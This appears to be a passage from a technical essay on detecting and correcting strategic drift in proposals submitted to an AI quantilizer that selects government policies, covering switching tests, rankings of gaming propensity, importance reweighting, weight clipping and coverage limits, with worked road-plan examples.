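The main obstacle for policy is time, because the simulations had 100 periods per run, which would take 25 years at four rounds a year. A government could use far fewer rounds by randomizing their order. If the selector favours long plans in four of eight rounds, there are 70 possible orders. If the real order fits the submissions better than any other, the p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. If it favours them in three of six rounds, there are 20 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%.

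Proposers also need time to notice what is winning, so each period might have to last several rounds. Running the test in many towns at once, with the favoured region chosen at random for each town, would be faster, but news of the winners would spread between towns.

### Whether the switching test is acceptable

CheckerBoard detection requires deliberately wrong decisions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues say another method is necessary where this is impossible or unethical. This objection is serious for policies, because a town could get a worse junction so that the government could study the people who submit proposals, and an author could have a good plan rejected because it had the wrong time horizon that month.

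The test might also cause the drift it is meant to detect. If long plans win for a year, consultancies will learn to write them, and some may keep doing so after the switch. A positive result would show that proposers can adapt to what the selector rewards, but not how much of the existing drift came from their doing so.

Some of the harm is avoidable, because a quantilizer already chooses by lottery among the top proposals. The government could leave the scoring and the cut-off unchanged and give each proposal of the favoured kind two tickets instead of one. Proposals that would otherwise have missed the cut still couldn't win. Doubling the tickets at most doubles any proposal's chance, so with q = 0.1 the limit on expected hidden cost would rise from 10 to at most 20 times the pool's average. This would also weaken the incentive, making a response harder to detect.

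Sometimes varying proposals' odds of selection for research seems defensible for small, reversible schemes of similar quality, if the government says so in advance and publishes the full record afterwards. It would be very hard to defend for a banking reform or a thirty-year toll contract. Even for small schemes, repeated blind samples should come first, since they can estimate the selector's effect without changing anyone's chance of winning.

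### Finding out who is drifting

A changing mix of authors can look like drift. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, makes the same point about changes in vocabulary. Applying each group's old rate to the new mix shows how much of a change the mix explains. Suppose consultancies wrote 30% of the pool before the selector was introduced and 40% afterwards, and residents wrote the rest. Suppose also that the share of plans with a thirty-year horizon rose from 42% to 65% among consultancies, from 12% to 25% among residents, and from 21% to 41% in the whole pool. At the old rates, the new mix alone would have raised the pool's share by three points, to 24%. The other 17 points come from the groups writing differently. The three points could still be strategic drift if consultancies joined because they expected to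 please the selector.

Identifying the groups or organizations most willing to adapt is harder. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies this problem in American health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. Some insurers exaggerate their patients' diagnoses, which costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. But an insurer that reports many illnesses may simply have sicker patients.

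Their model is a version of strategic classification, in which each insurer chooses a rate of diagnosis d and bears a cost for moving away from the honest rate h, which is what it would report without the incentive. A number λ measures its reluctance to game, so a low λ means that it games readily. In their example, the insurer maximizes

d − λ(d − h)²

The insurer's best choice is d = h + 1/(2λ). The government sees only d, which many combinations of h and λ can produce. An observed rate of 10% could come from an honest insurer with h = 10%, or from one with h = 0 that invented every diagnosis. The observed rate therefore shows only that λ is at least 1/(2d).

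| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| Honest rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Observed rate | 0.10 | about 0.14 (0.1367) |
| Lower limit on λ from the observed rate alone | 5 | 3.66 |
| λ from the observed and honest rates | 10 | 30 |

Insurer 1 games much more readily than Insurer 2, but ranking them by the lower limits wrongly suggests the opposite, because Insurer 2's patients are sicker. If the government knows the honest rate, it can calculate λ = 1/(2(d − h)), which is 1/(2 × 0.05) = 10 for Insurer 1 and 1/(2 × 0.0167) = 30 for Insurer 2.

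The same calculation would work for two consultancies' thirty-year plans if the government knew how often each firm would have proposed such plans without the selector. The government can estimate this from a blind baseline, which could be the firm's own bids before the announcement, adjusted for background drift, or bids from similar firms in the current blind sample.

Sampling error makes this much harder in practice. With 1,000 observed and 1,000 blind proposals per consultancy, the 95% interval for the first firm's λ would run from about 7 to 18. The second firm's excess of 1.7 points would be indistinguishable from zero, so its λ could be infinite. Few firms write even 100 road plans, so the government will usually have to compare groups, such as consultancies and residents. It can also report the excesses of 5 and 1.7 points directly, without assuming a formula for costs.

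Chang and colleagues propose a ranking to use when nobody knows the honest rates. They prove that if two insurers with the same rewards and costs faced the same patients, the one that reported more illness would have the lower λ. The method therefore estimates what each insurer would have reported for the other's patients. This requires data on every relevant difference between the patients, and each insurer must have some chance of covering any kind of patient.

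In simulations with 20 insurers whose patients differed greatly, auditing the seven that the best version of the new method ranked as most suspicious caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual cases. When the patients didn't differ, the new method had no advantage.

Chang and colleagues ran their real-world test on data from 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They treated each state as a single agent and compared rates of diabetes diagnosis in 2019, adjusting for age, other demographics and 2018 diagnoses. They then checked the resulting ranking of states against 104 facts about the states' health systems.

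States that ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating diagnoses. The strongest correlations were with the for-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech clinics (0.29, p = 0.036) and the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals (0.27, p = 0.053). This is weak evidence, because about five of 104 unrelated variables would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Better medical care could also lead to more diagnoses.

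The ranking could be even less reliable for policy proposals. Two consultancies may differ in their clients, engineers and politics, and no data set will record all of that. A wrong accusation could also hurt a residents' group more than a large firm with lawyers. Chang and colleagues suggest running such a ranking alongside existing audits at first, showing the results but not acting on them. A government could do the same, using the early rankings only to decide which proposers to interview.

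## Using the measured drift to reweight the base distribution

A government can correct for drift without accusing anyone of causing it. It keeps every proposal in the lottery but lowers the odds for kinds of proposal that have become too common and raises them for kinds that have become rare. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Nobody appears to have tried it on an AI that chooses among policies.

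### Three kinds of road plan

A proposal's weight is the density ratio turned upside down:

w = share of its kind in the reference distribution / share of its kind in the pool

Suppose every road plan is a local measure (such as speed bumps), a junction rebuild, or a toll contract, in which a company pays for a road and keeps the tolls. The pool has 1,000 plans, and toll contracts are four times as common in it as among plans by blind authors.

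| Kind | Reference share | Plans in the pool | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local measures | 60% | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Junction rebuilds | 30% | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Toll contracts | 10% | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |

The total weights are in the same proportions as the reference distribution. A reweighted quantilizer uses them as follows.

1. Rank the proposals by the selector's score, from highest to lowest.
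2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1.
3. Go down the ranking and add up the weights until the total reaches q. If the last proposal would take the total past q, count only part of its weight.
4. Draw one of these proposals, each with a chance equal to its counted weight divided by q.

An ordinary quantilizer chooses any given kind of proposal with probability at most 1/q times that kind's share of the pool. Reweighting replaces the pool share in this bound with the weighted share, which equals the reference share. With q = 0.1, the limit on expected hidden cost therefore falls from 40 times that of a blind proposal to 10 times.

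Suppose 1% of toll contracts contain a hidden disaster that does 100 units of harm, and no other plan has any hidden harm. A blind proposal then has an expected hidden harm of 0.1, and four of the 400 toll contracts in the pool contain disasters. If toll contracts take all the top places, an ordinary quantilizer draws from the best 100 of them. In the worst case these include all four disasters, and the expected harm is 4. The reweighted quantilizer also picks a toll contract every time, but it must draw from all 400 to reach a tenth of the total weight, so the chance of a disaster is 1% and the expected harm is 1. If local measures had the highest scores instead, it would draw from the best 50 of them.

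Unequal weights make averages less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,525 ≈ 656

The weighted pool therefore gives about as precise an average cost, for example, as 656 equally weighted proposals. But *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula rests on several rough approximations. The formula always gives at least 1, even when the weighted estimate is so erratic that its true effective sample size is zero. It also ignores which quantity is being estimated, although the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. In the road example, 656 is the figure for the whole pool, while the selector may be drawing from 400 plans or from 50.

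### Estimating the weights

Real proposals differ in many features at once, so a government can't simply count three kinds. It can instead train a classifier to tell reference proposals from pool proposals. As *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) explains, Bayes' theorem turns the classifier's odds into a density ratio, so ordinary classification software can do the work. Allowing for samples of different sizes, the formula is

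w = (pool size / reference size) × (probability of reference / probability of pool)

The reference sample has 50 toll contracts among 500 proposals, and the pool has 400 among 1,000. A good classifier gives a toll contract odds of 50 to 400, or 0.125, of coming from the reference sample. The pool is twice as large as the reference sample, so doubling the odds gives the correct weight of 0.25.

As in the classifier test for drift, each proposal's weight should come from a classifier that was not trained on it. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, add that a classifier's scores can be trusted as ratios only after separate calibration checks. For instance, if equal numbers of reference and pool proposals are held out, those with an estimated weight of about 0.25 should include one reference proposal for every four from the pool.

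Samples of different sizes can distort the estimates even with the correction in the formula. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, explain why this happens with boosted classifiers, which add up many small decision trees. Such a classifier typically starts by giving every proposal a 50% chance of coming from each sample and stops training before it fits the data fully. When the pool is twice as large as the reference sample, the formula turns that 50% into a weight of 2 instead of 1. Only relative weights affect the draw, so an error shared by all the weights would cancel out. But the classifier has the least data on rare kinds of proposal, so their weights will probably stay closest to 2.

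Awaya and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the errors in each sample separately and starting from a ratio of 1. This was more accurate than a boosted classifier in nearly all their tests, and the advantage was clearest when the samples differed in size. Another version of their method estimates how uncertain each ratio is.

The number of features matters too. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, study a similar method and prove that, under certain assumptions, its error shrinks at a rate of about

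N^(−2α/(2α + d))

where N is the size of each sample, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the ratio varies. With α = 1 and three features, halving this error takes about six times as many proposals. With 20 features it takes about 2,000 times as many. Estimation is easier if the ratio really depends on only a few features, but a government with a few hundred reference proposals should still base its weights on a handful.

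### Errors at the top of the ranking

Weights are hardest to estimate for the proposals that the selector is most likely to choose, because blind authors write few that score so highly. In the earlier example, 50 strategic proposals out of 10,000 filled half the places when q = 1%, and about 150 pool proposals, rather than the expected 100, exceeded the reference distribution's top-1% threshold. Each of the 150 should therefore have a weight of about 0.67, which makes them all candidates and reduces the strategic share from a half to a third.

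To calculate the weight of 0.67, the government has to count how many reference proposals exceed the threshold. A fresh sample of 1,000 would contain about 10, but could easily contain 4 or 17 by chance. With 4, the weight is 0.27 and the strategic proposals have a combined 13% chance of winning. With 17, the weight is 1.14, the list of candidates shrinks to about 88, and the strategic proposals' combined chance is 57%, which is worse than with no correction.

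The usual accuracy figures may not show such errors. The measure that Liu and Guo use counts an error in proportion to the square root of the product of the two densities, so errors about proposals that are rare in either sample barely affect it. A government should check the weights of top-scoring proposals separately.

It can also be more cautious by using a lower confidence limit for the reference share. If 10 of 1,000 reference proposals exceed the threshold, the 95% lower limit is about 5.4 of 1,000. The weight is then 0.36, and the strategic proposals' chance of winning is about 18%. But the selector has to draw from about 195 proposals instead of 100, so the expected score is lower.

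### Proposals that nobody submitted

Reweighting can change the proportions of what is in the pool, but it can't add anything. Suppose the kinds in the pool make up only a share m of the reference distribution. The weights restore the right proportions among those kinds, but their shares have to add up to 1, so each becomes 1/m times its reference share. For every kind a,

Q(a) ≤ R(a) / (qm)

With q = 0.1 and m = 0.8, the limit is 12.5 times the expected hidden cost of a blind proposal. If nobody in the road example submitted local measures, m would be 0.4, the limit would be 25 times that cost, and three quarters of the weighted pool would be junction rebuilds.

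The limit rises fairly slowly because it measures only hidden harm. It leaves out what the government loses if the missing fifth contained the best ideas.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies the same gap in recommender systems, where developers use records of past recommendations to judge a new way of choosing them. If the old system never recommended certain films, weighting the records gives a biased answer, and collecting more data of the same kind or using smaller weights won't remove the bias. One remedy in the paper is to allow only choices that the records cover and rescale the probabilities, which is the same as dividing by m. Another is to predict the missing results. A government could use predictions to estimate what it is missing, but a lottery can only draw from plans that someone has written.

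Survey researchers face the same limit when they use a reference sample to weight volunteers. Both *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) and *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) assume that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part.

The effective sample size does not show whether kinds of proposals are missing from the pool. If a fifth of the reference distribution is absent and the remaining kinds keep their relative proportions, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. According to Chen and colleagues, people often mistake missing coverage for only a loss of precision.

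The government can estimate m from the share of reference proposals that have a close counterpart in the pool. If 400 of 500 do, m is about 0.8. The estimate depends on what counts as close, and a stricter definition makes it smaller.

### Changes within a kind

Suppose toll contracts make up 10% of the pool, as in the reference distribution, but companies have learned to write them for the selector, and 20 of every 100 now hide a disaster, up from 1. Every weight is 1, so reweighting changes nothing. If toll contracts fill the top places, the expected harm is 20, or 200 times that of a blind proposal. If toll contracts had also become four times as common, reweighting would correct that increase but not the twentyfold rise in the share that hide a disaster.

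*Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method for correcting Uruguay's 2023 census, which missed some kinds of households more than others. The method assumes that similar households in the same small area were equally likely to take part. Where they were not, some of the error remains after weighting.

A government can look for such changes by comparing features it did not use to calculate the weights. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) defines the imbalance of a feature as its average in the weighted data minus its average in the reference data, and adjusts the weights so that chosen features match.

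Suppose the company may set its own prices in 30% of blind toll contracts but in 60% of those in the pool of 1,000. After weighting, toll contracts with free pricing make up 6% of the pool, compared with 3% of the reference distribution. The government can remove this imbalance by giving toll contracts with free pricing a weight of 3/24, or 0.125, and other toll contracts a weight of 7/16, or about 0.44. But this works only if somebody recorded who sets the prices, and each split leaves fewer reference proposals for estimating each weight.

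### Limiting large weights

A very large weight can give a single proposal too much influence. Suppose bus-lane plans make up 5% of what blind authors write, but only one of the 1,000 plans in the pool is for a bus lane. That plan gets a weight of 50. If it ranks high enough for its full weight to count, it has a 50% chance of winning.

The limit of 10 times the blind cost still holds, because it applies to the average over all the pools that might have arrived. But, as Carey notes, a real quantilizer has only samples from its base distribution. The government has just this one bus-lane plan, and it may be a bad one. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, also distinguish a guarantee on average from one for the data in hand. They show that learned weights tend to be too large for kinds that are common in the reference data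 but rare in the data to be weighted.

Their remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit B with B. With B = 10, the bus-lane plan's chance of winning falls to about 10%. The resulting bias is

Δ = 1 − average clipped weight

which is 0.04 here. Because no clipped weight is larger than the true weight, rescaling gives a new limit of 1/(q(1 − Δ)) times the blind cost, or 10.4. That is a small price for reducing one plan's chance of winning from 50% to 10%.

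Clipping is less useful in the three-kind example, where the largest weight is only 2.

| Limit on weights | Average weight | Effective sample size | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 656 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 723 | 11.8 times |
| 1 | 0.7 | 784 | 14.3 times |

Other experiments also found that the benefit of weighting depends on how extreme the weights are. *Beyond IPS* (2026) tested weighting on simulated advertising data. When the effective sample size was 20% to 40% of the full sample, weights clipped at 10, 20 or 100 reduced the error by 4.1 to 8.2 percentage points compared with no weights, with almost no difference between the three limits. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that clipping at 5, 10 or 50 left the typical error unchanged, because the test design already bounded the weights. The paper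 concludes that clipping can't make up for poor overlap between two samples.

In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026), clipping weights at B stops a few large ones from making an option look better than it is, but the bias grows with the share of weights above B. Raising B lowers that share, but in Wang and Goel's guarantee, the data needed can grow with the fourth power of B, so doubling B may require 16 times as many proposals.

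For a policy menu, the government could set the weight limit by choosing the largest chance of winning it will allow any one proposal. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 proposals, a maximum chance of 5% gives a limit of about 5. The limit does little about errors at the top of the ranking, where strategic proposals have small weights that may still be too large.

### Alternatives to reweighting

Several other methods also lower the limit on expected hidden cost. The table applies them to the three-kind example, with 500 reference proposals available.

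| Method | Limit, compared with a blind proposal | Can it supply kinds missing from the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 times | No |
| Reweight the pool | 10 times | No |
| Draw only from the reference sample | 10 times | Yes |
| Toss a coin between the pool and the reference sample | 25 times | Yes, half the time |
| Add the reference sample to the pool | 30 times, or 10 with weights | Yes |
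| Raise q to 0.4 | 10 times | No |

Drawing only from the reference sample avoids weights, but the top tenth of 500 proposals is only 50, and the people writing for the pool would be wasting their effort. It would also break any promise to the reference authors that people would select the proposals, which would make the next sample harder to keep blind. Using archived proposals would reduce this problem, but many of them would be out of date.

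The coin toss has the same problem with blindness. It also gives only partial protection, because half the time the selector draws from the unweighted pool, where it can still pick kinds of proposals that no blind author would write.

Adding the reference sample to the pool works better if the government also reweights the merged pool. That pool has 600 local measures, 450 junction rebuilds and 450 toll contracts, so the weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.33, and the effective sample size is about 1,216. Because a third of the merged pool comes from the blind reference sample, every kind of proposal is at least about a third as common there as in the reference distribution, so no true weight can be much above 3.

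Statisticians use the same idea to make ratios easier to estimate. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one of two distributions with an equal mixture of the two, which keeps the ratio at or below 2. According to the paper, this method generally works well with unequal samples and poor overlap. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates a similar bounded ratio and then converts it back to the ordinary ratio. A government can use these methods to calculate weights even if it never lets the selector choose a blind author's plan.

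Raising q is the simplest option, because it requires only an estimate of the largest density ratio, r. With r = 4, a selector that draws from the top 40% has the same limit as a reweighted one that draws from the top 10%. But the selector also becomes less selective when the best plans are of kinds that haven't drifted. If local measures scored highest, it would draw from 400 plans instead of 50. And if r is above 10, even drawing at random from the whole pool leaves the limit above 10.

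A government can also suspend the selector for a round and let people choose. It could announce in advance that it will do so if the estimated limit passes 20 or m falls below 0.7. Sachdeva and colleagues tested a related approach, considering only strategies that rarely rely on choices missing from the records, and found it particularly effective. Suspension is the safest response when the government can't estimate the weights reliably. However, people who oppose the selector could trigger a suspension by distorting the pool, and officials who favour it may be tempted to change the thresholds.

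### Real improvements and new ideas

If toll contracts have become more common because companies found a better way to finance safe roads, reweighting seems to penalize that improvement. The weights depend on how common a kind of plan is, not on its results, so they also can't be used to distinguish a better plan from one that only looks better.

The penalty is smaller than it looks, because reweighting doesn't change the scores. In the first example, toll contracts kept a 100% chance of winning even though each one's weight fell to a quarter. The difference is that the government now picks from all 400 of them instead of only the 100 with the highest scores. That is a loss if the score is a good guide to quality among toll contracts, but the government reweights because the score may be a poor guide.

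A correction for gaming may encourage improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can game a firm's admission rule or become better qualified. In one case, a firm that ignores gaming sets a low threshold, and only some unqualified people improve while many game the rule. A firm that expects gaming sets a higher threshold, which leaves unqualified people less room to game. But when improving is too hard, people only game. Weights are less precise than a threshold because they lower the chances of gamed and improved plans of the same kind equally.

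The objection is stronger for new ideas. A kind of proposal that never appears in the reference sample gets a weight of zero, so it can't win however good it is. The reweighting restores the limit on hidden cost by excluding every new idea that blind authors didn't also have.

A government could send such proposals to a human panel, which might approve some for small trials. The government could then give an approved kind of proposal a fixed share of the base distribution. If that share is 2% and q = 0.1, the selector has at most a 20% chance of choosing that kind. The original guarantee doesn't cover those choices, so the government would have to rely on the panel's judgement and the trial results.

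### How proposers respond to the correction

Proposers will eventually learn that the government gives some kinds of proposal less weight. If the government calculates the weights after submissions close, they will still correct the mix of measured kinds. For example, if everyone abandons toll contracts for junction rebuilds, the weights for that round will reflect the change, and only precision and coverage will suffer.

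The correction also weakens the incentive to submit the same kind of plan as everyone else. Toll contracts together have 10% of the total weight whether companies submit 100 or 400, so each additional contract reduces the weight of the others. But proposers then gain more from plans that are classified as an underrepresented kind, whatever the plans contain. Over time, drift may move from features that the government measures to features that it doesn't.

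Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze a similar problem for someone who makes decisions from data that people can manipulate. In their model, what the decision-maker observes is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is what a person would do without any incentive, γ is that person's ability to game, β is how strongly the decision depends on x, and m (unrelated to coverage) is how easy x is to manipulate. The aim is to estimate η. If m = 1, and η and γ are independent with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error is

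(1 − β)² + β⁴

A naive decision-maker learns from ungamed data that x equals η, and sets β = 1. People then game the rule, and the error is 1, no better than ignoring x. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the relationship, β can settle at about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it produces, and the error is 0.32. Committing in advance to a β of about 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, because the weaker rule gives people less reason to manipulate the data, which more than makes up for using the data less.

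This suggests that re-estimating everything each round may not be the best approach for a policy menu. A government could instead commit to a selector that gives less weight to easily changed features, such as a stated time horizon, than the latest data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik also cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can make classification more accurate when people game it. However, Frankel and Kartik's model treats all manipulation as gaming, so it leaves out proposers who respond by improving their plans.

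Re-estimation may never settle. Suppose the government also adjusts the selector's score after each round, and proposers react to the previous adjustment. If toll contracts start 30 points above their reference share, and each gap is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, they will next be 15 points below it and then 7.5 above. If each gap is instead 1.2 times the size of the last, they will be 36 points below and then about 43 above.

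*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that influence the data they predict, gives the general result that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the function that measures errors is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Without those assumptions, convergence isn't guaranteed.

More hopefully, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that if part of what a model predicts doesn't depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining converges towards that stable part, even when the model's influence is much larger. In a proposal pool, the stable part might be the quality of a policy. But the theorem concerns models that learn from observed outcomes, and a government rarely learns how the policies it didn't choose would have turned out.

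Even with convergence and matching shares, proposers may still be writing for the selector through features outside the weights. After each round, people should read a random sample of the candidates alongside blind proposals of the same kind with similar scores, without knowing which are which. If they consistently find more hidden costs among the candidates, the weights are missing something, and the government should suspend the selector until it knows what.
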